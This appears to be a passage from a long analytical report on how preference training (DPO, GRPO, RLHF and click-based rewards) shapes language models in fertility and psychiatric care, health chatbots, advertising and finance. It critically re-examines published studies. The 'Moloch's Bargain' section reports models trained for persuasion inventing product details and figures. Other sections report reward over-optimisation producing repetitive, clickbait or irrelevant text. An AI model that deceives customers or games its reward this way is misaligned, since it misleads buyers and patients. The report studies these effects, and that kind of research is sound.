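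- For group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model wrote several answers to each case, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A program calculated the score by comparing four of the five decisions with the record.
- For in-context learning, they put treatment guidelines in the prompt and did no further training.

DPO and GRPO training used a set of 1,678 cases with extra examples of rare treatments and of the SFT model's common mistakes. The table gives the percentage of decisions that matched the record. A diagnosis answer counts as a match if it contains at least one of the recorded diagnoses.

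| Decision | SFT | In-context learning | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type | 92.6 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 92.6 |
| Treatment | 73.8 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| Drug regimen | 63.7 | 59.4 | 60.9 | 62.4 |
| Average of these three | 76.7 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Initial diagnosis | 87.5 | 87.2 | 41.3 | 89.4 |

GRPO had the highest average, but its lead over SFT was less than half a point. It gained 2.7 points on treatment, or about 22 of the roughly 820 test records, but did worse than SFT on the drug regimen. Liu and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance. One of the largest gains was for embryo testing for single-gene disorders, where the F1 score rose from 56 to 77 percent. The reported rates imply that GRPO found 10 of 16 such cases and SFT found 7.

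Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing who or what had written each answer. They rated the SFT and GRPO answers, compared them with the treating physician's original plan, and chose the best of the three.

| | SFT | GRPO | Original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (1–5) | 4.04 | 3.99 | – |
| Reasoning (1–5) | 4.17 | 4.08 | – |
| Feasibility of the plan (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.09 | – |
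| Irrelevant or invented content | 18.6% | 15.0% | – |
| Chosen as best | 51.2% | 26.2% | 22.7% |

The specialists chose SFT about twice as often as GRPO, even though the ratings differed by only about a tenth of a point. A small rating advantage can produce a large gap in choices if it is fairly consistent. The differences in reasoning and feasibility were statistically significant, but only barely after correction for multiple tests.

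Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO neglected the reasoning because its reward covered only the decisions, whereas the SFT model had learned by imitating complete explanations. Their suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it by adding reasoning to the reward. A hospital that wants its doctors to be able to check a model's plan should include the explanation in the reward.

Neither measure is a good guide to which plan was best for the patient. The automatic measure counts the recorded plan as the right answer, although several drug regimens may suit the same woman. The original plans would score 100 percent on this measure, yet the specialists chose them least often. But specialists can be convinced by a well-argued plan that is wrong, and the model they preferred produced more irrelevant or invented content. A stronger test would use outcomes, such as pregnancies and complications.

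The study also provides little evidence on whether clinicians prefer answers from a model trained with SFT to answers from one trained on preferences. Clinicians never saw the DPO model's answers, and no clinician compared two answers to produce the DPO pairs. The GRPO model was trained using a program's score.

DPO's result on the initial diagnosis points to a risk in building pairs this way. Liu and colleagues think the chosen and rejected answers shared so much text that the useful signal was diluted. Another possible cause is that in 300 of the 1,678 cases, the SFT model's answer already matched the record on treatment and drug regimen but was still used as the rejected one. In those cases, training made a largely correct answer less likely, perhaps only because of its wording. Developers should check that a model's own answers are worse than the chosen ones before using them as rejected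 examples.

### Psychiatry: a reward model that recognises clarity more easily than accuracy

A reward can include the quality of an explanation if a model is trained to score it. For *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked five psychiatry experts to define a good answer. The experts settled on three criteria: clinical accuracy and completeness, clarity and concision, and organisation and logical coherence. A reward model learned to apply these criteria from 18,569 questions and answers based on 4,474 psychiatry articles. The researchers then used its scores to train Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, so psychiatrists did not have to judge each new answer.

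To check the reward model, three clinicians assessed 521 pairs of answers, each with one answer from the original 8-billion-parameter model and one from the version trained on the reward. The third column below shows how often the reward model and the clinicians favoured the same answer, excluding pairs that either called a tie. The last column is calculated from the clinicians' ratings, as explained below.

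| Criterion | Pairs without a tie | Same choice | Always choosing the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness | 205 | 147 (71.7%) | about 69% |
| Clarity and concision | 152 | 152 (100%) | about 96% |
| Organisation and coherence | 72 | 70 (97.2%) | about 95% |

Suppose a developer trains a model on these scores, with equal weight on each criterion. In 100 pairs that differ in clarity, the reward model pushes the language model in the right direction every time. In 100 that differ in accuracy, it pushes the right way about 72 times and the wrong way 28 times, a net gain of 44. Training would therefore favour clarity more than twice as consistently. Clarity is probably also easier to learn, because a model can shorten its sentences without knowing any more psychiatry. The answers would probably become readable first and more accurate later, if at all.

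The 72 percent may not be a poor result, since physicians also often disagree when comparing medical answers. But the design of the check makes all three figures hard to interpret. Clinicians rated the trained model's answer clearer in 63.9 percent of pairs and less clear in about 2.5 percent. Someone who always picked the trained model's answer, without reading either, would therefore have agreed with the clinicians in about 96 percent of the pairs where they saw a difference in clarity. The same calculation gives about 95 percent for organisation and 69 percent for accuracy.

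The reward model did only slightly better than this, assuming the ratings and the choices in the check correspond. It would also be expected to favour the trained model, which had learned to raise its scores. Pairs of answers sampled from a single model would show more clearly whether the reward model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The training improved accuracy, even though its signal for accuracy was noisy. On 1,737 difficult multiple-choice questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 28.3 to 32.4 percent, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 24.8 to 30.4 percent. Medical students scored 30.9 percent. Style did not count toward the scores. The method also beat SFT and ordinary GRPO at every model size.

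Clarity nevertheless improved in more explanations than accuracy did. Clinicians found fewer clinical errors in 48.9 percent of the trained model's explanations and more in 22.3 percent, so accuracy got worse far more often than clarity did. When both models gave the wrong final answer, the trained model's explanation scored 0.91 points higher for clarity and 0.42 points higher for accuracy. Lin and colleagues count this as an improvement in explanation quality. Clearer explanations could also make a wrong answer easier to believe, so a clinic should test whether its doctors still catch the mistakes.

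### Comfort: what happens when the doctor's reply is the rejected one

Doctors who answer questions online are often brief, and a frightened patient may want comfort as well as a diagnosis. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, tried to train a small model to comfort patients. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite about 50,000 real exchanges from a medical website so that the patient's question expressed fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust. The doctor's rewritten reply was meant to soothe that emotion while keeping the medical information. For DPO, the rewritten reply was the chosen response and the doctor's original was the rejected one.

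The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B in several ways, including Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which uses the same labels as DPO but treats each response separately instead of in pairs. Another language model scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring the trained models' replies were. To estimate how much medical knowledge remained, the researchers used BLEU-1, which is based on the share of a reply's words that also appear in a reference reply.

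| Version of the model | Average emotional score | Overlap with doctors' replies | Overlap with rewritten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | 12.8 | 17.6 |
| Prompted to be comforting | 0.64 | 12.3 | 17.5 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 | 44.5 |
| KTO | 0.63 | 27.5 | 44.5 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 | 37.7 |

DPO produced the most comforting replies, but prompting alone achieved 0.10 of the 0.13-point gain. DPO's replies overlapped with both kinds of reference more than the original model's did, but less than SFT's. This overlap doesn't establish how much medical content survived, because two replies can share most of their words and give opposite advice, and a correct reply can use different words from the doctor's.

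In one sample exchange, a patient describes burning and pins and needles in his feet and asks whether doctors can test for nerve damage. The SFT model suggests he may have neuropathy, recommends a neurologist and an MRI scan of the spine, and names two drugs. The DPO model tells him he is right to seek help and proposes an appointment to discuss "medications and lifestyle adjustments", but doesn't answer his question about a test.

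Another patient fears that he caught HIV when a condom broke, although he has tested negative several times over the past three months. The DPO model's reply is more comforting than the others, but it also says the model will prescribe antiretroviral drugs to reduce his risk. A chatbot can't prescribe drugs, and preventive treatment has to begin within about three days of exposure. The SFT model's reply also contains a serious error, stating that not everyone with HIV will develop HIV. All of these versions have only one billion parameters, so none was likely to give reliable medical advice.

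How the pairs were built may explain the thin replies. The chosen and rejected responses were meant to contain the same medical facts, so the most consistent difference between them was tone. DPO therefore taught the model tone, and nothing in the data penalised a comforting reply that left out the facts. Tsai and Chen similarly suggest that DPO could add little knowledge because both responses already contained it. Using doctors' replies as rejected examples could also discourage their other typical traits, such as getting to the point.

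A developer could correct for this with a second kind of pair, in which both replies are equally warm but only the chosen one tells the patient what to do. In a third kind, the rejected reply could be one that soothes someone who needs an ambulance. The researchers used no human judges, so it would also be worth asking patients whether they felt comforted, since a sentence such as "I'm proud of you for taking this crucial step" may raise an emotional score and still irritate an adult patient with sore feet.

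### OpenAI's physician reviews

These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. The main public information about a system that millions of people use comes from the company that makes it. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and that their feedback had directly informed training. By June the total had passed 700,000, or about 2,700 per physician, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). The reviewers worked in 49 languages and 26 specialties. They looked for missing context, excessive confidence, unclear next steps and failures to recommend medical care, which covers most of the behaviours in the headache example.

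OpenAI says it turns this feedback into rubrics and other criteria for evaluating responses, the approach behind its HealthBench test. The company does not describe training on preference pairs, so the programme is evidence that a large developer values physicians' judgements, but weaker evidence that comparisons are the best way to use them.

OpenAI also compared its models with doctors. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses from the physicians and the models. OpenAI reports that the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above both the physicians and OpenAI's older models on every criterion, including accuracy, communication and completeness. The panel also found that the model missed fewer warning signs and more often asked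 for context when needed.

This is a company's evaluation of its own product, so outsiders would need to repeat it before a hospital could rely on the ranking. A model trained to match physicians' ideas of a good written answer has an advantage when other physicians are the judges. Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians also tend to choose longer responses, which a model can easily produce. Doctors usually do more than write one reply, since they can examine the patient and find out what happened next.

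OpenAI also reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months. It measured this by automatically monitoring real conversations, which are more realistic than test questions. But the figure depends on what the monitor can detect, and readers can't tell from a relative change how common the errors were to begin with.

### How often did ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

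OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it within days. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 case descriptions and made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from friends or family. This gave 960 responses. ChatGPT Health had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately.

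The result that received the most attention, including from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, was that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 came from two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these would reduce the error rate from 52 to 17 percent, which shows how much the rate depends on the choice of cases.

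The asthma errors are still worrying. In one version, ChatGPT Health described the patient's slightly high carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, but then dismissed the danger, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. The reply included the relevant fact but gave it too little weight, and comparisons are meant to correct that kind of mistake. A pair could contain two replies that both mention the carbon dioxide, with only the chosen one sending him to hospital.

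A friend's reassurance could also change the advice. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, remarks from friends or family raised the share of recommendations that changed from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. About half of the changes were towards less urgent care, though most stayed within the acceptable range. Developers could train against this by adding the same remark to a prompt and keeping the labels the same.

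The failure in the test of suicidal patients was more erratic. The platform showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 versions of a case about a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal lab results, the banner disappeared from all 16, even though normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The platform displays this banner separately from the model's reply, so better preference pairs might not fix the problem.

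The format of the test may have influenced the triage results as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues required a single letter as the recommendation and told the model to choose one even if it would normally ask questions first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the basic version of each case, without the added remarks or obstacles. For the four emergency descriptions, the error rate depended heavily on how they asked:

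| Patient's message | Form of the answer | Too little urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and instructions | One letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

In every free-text error, the model recommended care the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". That is a much smaller mistake than telling someone to wait two days, though it may still be too slow for a patient who is struggling to breathe. In many free-text answers, the model also told patients to go to hospital if they had a certain symptom, or asked them to check something and report back. A single-message test can't measure what would have happened next. The headache example has the same problem, since asking a question is good only if it doesn't delay urgent help.

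Models sometimes did better when they could answer in free text. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, using their own asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 correct attempts to 25, while two Claude models were correct every time in both formats. The 52 percent is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would fail real patients. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not have access to ChatGPT Health, so their results can't show that it was safe.

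Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a blinded comparison of three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 7 of 150 responses and too much in 8. Among the 50 high-risk responses, it recommended too little in 4, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions differed from those in the Mount Sinai study, so it is uncertain whether ChatGPT-5.5 improves on ChatGPT Health. The near balance between the two kinds of error is also concerning. If missing an emergency is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary visit, a model with the right threshold should usually recommend too much urgency far more often than too little.

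## What has preference training achieved in marketing?

An advertiser can build preference pairs from its audience's clicks instead of asking judges for their opinions. Hospitals can rarely collect the equivalent data, which would show which of two replies left the patient healthier.

Clicks don't measure everything a judge considers, though. In the invented pair about magnesium tablets, the judge rejected the copy that cited a trial on migraines. Many people have migraines, so that copy might well attract more clicks than a sentence about normal muscle function. If it did, a developer who labelled the pair by clicks would reverse the judge's label and teach the model to make a prohibited claim.

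### What a click measures

The usual measure is the click-through rate (CTR), which is the number of clicks on an advert divided by the number of times it appeared on someone's screen (impressions). A higher CTR doesn't always mean more sales.

Suppose advert A has a click-through rate of 3.3 percent, and 2 percent of the people who click buy something. Advert B has a click-through rate of 3.0 percent, but 2.5 percent of the people who click buy something. Over 100,000 impressions, A gets 3,300 clicks and 66 sales, and B gets 3,000 clicks and 75 sales. A preference label based on clicks would mark A as the better advert, even though B sells more.

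Sales would be a better label than clicks, but they are rare. After 2,000 impressions, advert A would have about 66 clicks and only one or two sales, too few for a useful comparison. Neither clicks nor sales measure whether the advert was true or whether the buyer will trust the company again.

Click records can also mislead if the company did not run an experiment. Imagine a shop that sends emails with an urgent subject line mostly in December and a plain one mostly in February:

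| Subject line | December | February | Both months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 9,000 sent, 4% clicked | 1,000 sent, 2% clicked | 3.8% |
| Plain | 1,000 sent, 5% clicked | 9,000 sent, 2.5% clicked | 2.75% |

The plain line does better in each month, but the urgent one looks better overall because people click more before Christmas. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) warns that time trends like this can affect both what a company writes and how people respond. For similar reasons, Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) argue in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that training on readers' responses requires knowing what the text itself caused.

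An A/B test solves the problem by showing each version to a random part of the audience. In a 2024 study, Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on the results of A/B tests of marketing emails. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that the models wrote subject lines with a higher click-through rate than human-written ones.

### AdLlama: a reward model trained on Facebook clicks

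The largest published trial comes from Meta. When an advertiser on Facebook types in ad text, Meta's Text Generation tool suggests variations, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. The first version of the tool used a model trained with SFT to imitate rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained the successor model, AdLlama, on clicks.

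They started with records from an older tool, in which advertisers wrote several texts for the same ad. The image, title and target audience stayed the same, so two texts from one ad made a natural preference pair, and the text with the higher click-through rate was treated as the chosen one. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 impressions each, which gave them about 7 million pairs.

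Even with the rest of the ad held constant, the two texts may have reached different kinds of people. The older tool automatically tested the texts and favoured the ones that attracted more engagement, so some of the difference in clicks may reflect who saw each text.

The researchers then trained a reward model on the pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. A second model, trained to predict each text's CTR directly, was worse at ranking similar texts. This makes sense, because a restaurant's ads may get far more clicks than an estate agent's, and a model can predict much of that difference without learning which of two restaurant ads is better. Comparing two texts from the same ad removes the difference between industries.

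In the last step they trained the language model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

The first two terms are the standard RLHF objective. The third subtracts α points for every token, because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long.

The reward model's score rose reliably during training, but after a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant, a sign of over-optimisation. To choose which saved version of the model to use, Jiang and colleagues monitored training with a second reward model, trained on different data, and asked people to compare a small number of ads. The second reward model can expose errors that come from quirks in the first one's data, but not errors that come from using clicks as labels, since both models would learn to reward exaggerations that readers click on.

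### How can 57 percent accuracy be enough?

Meta's reward model picked the text with the higher click-through rate in only about 57 percent of pairs it had not been trained on, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

Part of the explanation is that the labels themselves are unreliable. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.1 and 3.3 percent, and each gets 2,000 impressions. The standard error of the difference between the observed rates is about

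√(2 × 0.032 × 0.968 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0056

This is almost three times the true difference of 0.002, so the better text comes out ahead in only about 64 percent of such tests. With that many wrong labels, a reward model that identified the better text 75 percent of the time would score

0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.57

Many of Meta's texts had more than 2,000 impressions, and nobody knows the true differences, so this only illustrates how a useful reward model can look weak.

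A weak signal is also more useful with more texts to choose from. If scores and CTRs both follow a bell curve, 57 percent accuracy on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the highest-scoring of ten texts would therefore raise CTR by about 0.22 × 1.54 = 0.34 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is a tenth of the average CTR, clicks would rise by roughly 3 percent.

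A single advertiser might not notice such a gain, and would often get worse ad text than before. These mistakes largely average out across hundreds of thousands of ads, unless the reward model makes the same kind of mistake everywhere.

### The trial with 34,849 advertisers

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly assigned 17,217 American advertisers to AdLlama and 17,632 others to a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model built on the same Llama 2 model.

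| Outcome per advertiser | SFT model | AdLlama | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% |
| Ad variations created | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% |

The increase in click-through rate was statistically significant (p = 0.0296), but its size is uncertain. The reported standard error gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 13 percent. The estimated increase also depends on the adjustment for differences between advertisers. Without adjustment, the rates were 3.04 and 3.44 percent, a relative increase of 13 percent.

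The trial measured the effect of the whole tool, which may differ from the effect of better wording. Advertisers with AdLlama created about the same number of ads but more variations of each. Meta's delivery system shows variations that perform well more often, so more variations could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. But the results included ads for which the advertiser ignored the suggestions, so the effect on ads that used them may have been larger than 6.7 percent.

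The comparison was with an SFT model that had not learned from clicks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain an SFT model could have achieved without reinforcement learning, by imitating the ads with the most clicks. It also doesn't show that AdLlama's texts outperform those that advertisers write themselves.

All of the researchers then worked for Meta, which earns its money from advertising. They describe the result as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but this is true only if the additional clickers buy about as often as the others. They acknowledge that they used CTR as a proxy for purchases, which were too rare to train on. The trial did not test whether the ads were accurate, although advertisers had to approve each text before it ran and could reject false claims about their own products.

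### Alibaba: learning from noisy tests

The Chinese company Alibaba used clicks to train a model that writes product titles for its shopping sites. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) first tried ordinary DPO on 50,000 pairs. The resulting titles had a higher click-through rate than the human-written ones for only 42.1 percent of products.

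They suspected that many labels were wrong because most products had too few views. To check, they trained separate models on pairs from products in three ranges of view counts and tested every model on reliable pairs. Accuracy was 52.3 percent for models trained on products with at most 100 views, 54.9 percent for 101 to 500, and 57.6 percent for more than 500.

The first part of their solution was to improve the candidate titles. For each product, they retrieved five successful titles for similar products and had a model imitate the style of each, instead of sampling repeatedly from the same prompt. They tested the resulting 1 million titles, covering 200,000 products, against the human-written titles for two weeks. Each new title that won became the chosen response in a pair, with the human-written title as the rejected one.

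Second, they gave some pairs more weight in the DPO loss:

weight = gain × confidence

The gain is larger when the new title's winning margin is wider relative to the biggest margin for that product. To measure confidence, the researchers repeated the test on a second group of users. Pairs with the same winner in both tests received a confidence of 1, and the others received 0.5.

The second test matters because any of a product's five new titles could win by luck. If all six titles are equally good, at least one new title will appear to beat the human-written one in five cases out of six. The second test can't remove all of these false winners, because a new title that is only as good as the human-written one will beat it again half the time.

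The researchers then trained several models and tested one title from each on a million new products:

| Method | Share of titles that beat the human-written one | CTR compared with human-written titles |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 41.0% | −9.83% |
| Imitating one successful title | 48.7% | −0.6% |
| SFT on winning titles | 52.3% | +0.92% |
| DPO | 56.0% | +3.48% |
| DPO with weighted pairs | 60.2% | +4.76% |

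Unlike Meta's trial, this comparison includes an SFT model that had also learned from clicks. Most of the improvement over human-written titles came from DPO. This may be because SFT used only the best new title for each product, whereas DPO also used the differences between the winning titles and those they had beaten. But in every pair, a model had written the chosen title and a person had written the rejected one, so the DPO model may partly have learned to avoid the habits of human sellers. Chen and colleagues' examples suggest that this would often help, because the human-written titles were informative but stuffed with keywords.

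When Alibaba used the weighted model across the whole platform, click-through rate rose by 1.11 percent, less than a quarter of the gain in the test. Revenue per thousand views rose by 1.02 percent. If advertisers pay per click, revenue would rise with clicks whether or not anyone bought more, so the revenue increase is weak evidence of additional sales.

### When a winning word takes over

Training on click data can also lead a model to overuse whatever drew clicks in testing. *From What Works to Why It Works* describes a model fine-tuned on the results of A/B tests. The word "shocking" appeared in 0.7 percent of the model's headlines before this training and 43.7 percent afterwards. The model also used more hyperbole and a narrower vocabulary.

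An A/B test measures how well a headline does when other headlines are still ordinary. Readers may click on "shocking" if they see it once a week, but they will probably start to ignore it if it appears in almost every second headline. A company can't detect this from tests run while the word was rare, no matter how many it runs. Marketing is unusual in this respect, since advice to call an ambulance is just as useful when other patients get it too.

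The proposed remedy is to include behavioural hypotheses in the training input, such as the idea that readers click to resolve a question or because a story has a clear protagonist. The model can then attribute a headline's success to curiosity instead of to one word. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) presents a similar approach, using 32,487 headline tests from the website Upworthy. The approach might make headlines more varied, but not necessarily more honest, because a misleading headline can also arouse curiosity.

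### Moloch's Bargain: do persuasive models deceive?

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models that learn to win customers also learn to mislead them. They used Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to write sales pitches for electronics from Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches for a product, and twenty shoppers simulated by GPT-4o mini explained what they thought of the pitches and chose one.

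The researchers trained the models in two ways. In the first, they used supervised fine-tuning on the pitch that most shoppers preferred and discarded the other. In the second, they also trained the model to predict the shoppers' comments. In both cases, they instructed the model to stay true to the product description.

In one example, the original model advertised a Garmin watch case without mentioning the case's material. After the first kind of training, the model advertised high-quality materials. After the second, it described the case as soft silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

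The abstract reports that a 6.3 percent increase in sales came with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Shoppers had to choose one of two pitches, and the 6.3 percent increase means that the trained Llama model won 56.3 percent of contests instead of 50. The share of pitches that were deceptive rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, a relative increase of 14.0 percent.

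El and Zou repeated the experiment with different shoppers. The first group had short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The second group's profiles listed only age, sex, education, income and type of area. GPT-4o judged which pitches were deceptive.

| Shoppers | Model | Training | Win rate against original model | Deceptive pitches before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
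| Biographies | Qwen | Winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Biographies | Llama | Winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Biographies | Llama | Pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Winning pitches | 54.0% | 1.17% | 1.27% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Pitches and comments | 57.8% | 1.17% | 1.23% |
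| Demographics | Llama | Winning pitches | 58.8% | 2.44% | 2.70% |
| Demographics | Llama | Pitches and comments | 57.1% | 2.44% | 3.58% |

The 14 percent increase is not robust, because it comes entirely from one of three checks. GPT-4o checked each set of 1,024 pitches three times, and flagged 18, 26 and 26 of the original Llama model's pitches as deceptive, compared with 28, 26 and 26 of the trained model's. Qwen's deception rate rose more clearly with the first group of shoppers, but its pitches hardly sold better, so its results show little trade-off between sales and honesty.

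The last row is stronger evidence, with GPT-4o flagging 22, 24 and 29 pitches before training and 33, 36 and 41 afterwards. Deception also rose at least slightly in all eight comparisons, which would be surprising if training had no effect, although the comparisons share baselines and so are not independent. The results suggest that rewarding persuasion makes false claims somewhat more common, but they don't establish that a given gain in sales always comes with the same loss of honesty.

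The researchers' experiment with social media posts supports the same conclusion. With the first group of simulated users, Qwen won 57.5 percent of contests for likes after training on comments, and the share of its posts with invented figures rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. Llama also won more likes, but its share of such posts fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent. So a model can win more likes without inventing more figures, and whether it invents more may depend on how it behaved before training.

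### What can simulated buyers show?

El and Zou also asked real people to choose between pitches from the original Llama model and the one trained on pitches and comments. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2 percent, close to the 55.9 percent among simulated shoppers. These choices came from only 38 people judging 49 products, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of about 0.0002 suggests. It is still a useful check that the training did more than fit GPT-4o mini's preferences.

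Neither group could detect false claims by using the product. A real customer who receives a plastic watch case instead of a silicone one can return it and write an angry review. El and Zou note that real users might therefore discourage invented claims. Click data wouldn't include this feedback, because customers click before the product arrives.

Simulated buyers are also a risky substitute for A/B tests. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* (2026) compares language models' predictions with the results of real Upworthy headline tests and concludes that the raw predictions are both noisy and biased. Asking more simulated buyers doesn't remove the bias, because twenty shoppers played by GPT-4o mini will probably all overrate the same words. Amazon's *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) proposes a framework for checking simulated users against real results and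 predicts that specialised models will do better than general ones.

For now, simulated buyers seem most useful for discarding weak drafts and for cheaply testing how a reward might lead a model to behave badly. A company could run El and Zou's experiment on its own products before showing anyone an ad, but it would still need real customers to learn whether the ads sell.

### Adding rules to the reward: Baidu's RELATE

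The most direct response to these problems is to reward qualities besides persuasion. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for search ads at the Chinese company Baidu. A separate model predicts how likely a viewer is to click on an ad and then convert, for example by making a purchase. The system uses GRPO, without preference pairs, to train Qwen3 8B to raise that prediction. Other rewards cover length, format, relevance, correctness, compliance with advertising rules, and diversity.

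The diversity reward penalises phrases of two to ten words that appear too often across the generated ads, so a model that put "shocking discounts" in half of them would lose points. RELATE applies some penalties directly to the words that cause them. If an otherwise good ad contains one banned word, the model learns to avoid that word instead of the whole ad.

Wang and colleagues added the rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps:

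| Rewards | Predicted conversion | Diversity | Relevance, correctness and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format only | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Adding predicted conversion | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Adding diversity | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Adding relevance, correctness and compliance | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Same rewards, with penalties on individual words | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

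Rewarding predicted conversion more than tripled it, but the ads became repetitive and their relevance, correctness and compliance fell sharply. The remaining rewards fixed these problems but removed about three quarters of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may never have been real, because the model may have exploited errors in the prediction. The rest may have come from irrelevant or forbidden claims that would have persuaded people. The researchers can't tell how much came from each, because they did not show the intermediate models' ads to customers.

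They did test the finished system on real traffic:

| Model | Passed Baidu's compliance check | Conversions per impression |
|---|---|---|
| Older production model | 73.0% | Baseline |
| SFT on successful ads, with automatic corrections | 82.7% | +5.25% |
| RELATE | 93.98% | +9.19% |

RELATE's conversion rate was about 3.7 percent higher than the SFT model's, so more than half of the total gain came from the earlier upgrade. Human annotators compared 300 pairs of ads and judged RELATE's better in 49 percent, equal in 42 percent and worse in 9 percent. As in Meta's trial, the company tested its own product, and it used its own software to determine which ads complied with the rules.

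RELATE shows that a model can both follow more rules and sell more than these baselines, but about 6 percent of its ads still failed the compliance check. Wang and colleagues defined quality as a minimum that every ad must meet, but trained the model on a combined reward, in which persuasiveness can offset a broken rule. A company selling magnesium tablets should therefore also check every finished ad and block any that says or implies that the tablets treat a disease, however many people would click on it.

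## What has preference training achieved in financial advice?

The public evidence that people's choices can train a model to advise savers is little more than one small experiment, which mainly rewarded politeness. Other studies use comparisons or ratings only to evaluate advice. Financial advice has no published equivalent of the ad writer that Meta trained on clicks from millions of adverts.

*AI Financial Advice* (2026) reports that around half of its survey respondents asked chatbots about money. The models' advice broadly matched economists' theory of how households should save and spend over a lifetime, although nobody had explicitly optimised the models for household decisions. The advice also varied with users' gender and financial literacy, partly because different groups asked different questions and partly because the models responded differently to otherwise identical prompts.

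Companies have begun to build products for these users. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, launched in May, that lets Americans connect their bank accounts. More than 50 finance professionals helped evaluate it. On a benchmark that combines their grades with a measure of accuracy, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5. The announcement gives no score for a human adviser and does not mention training on the professionals' judgements.

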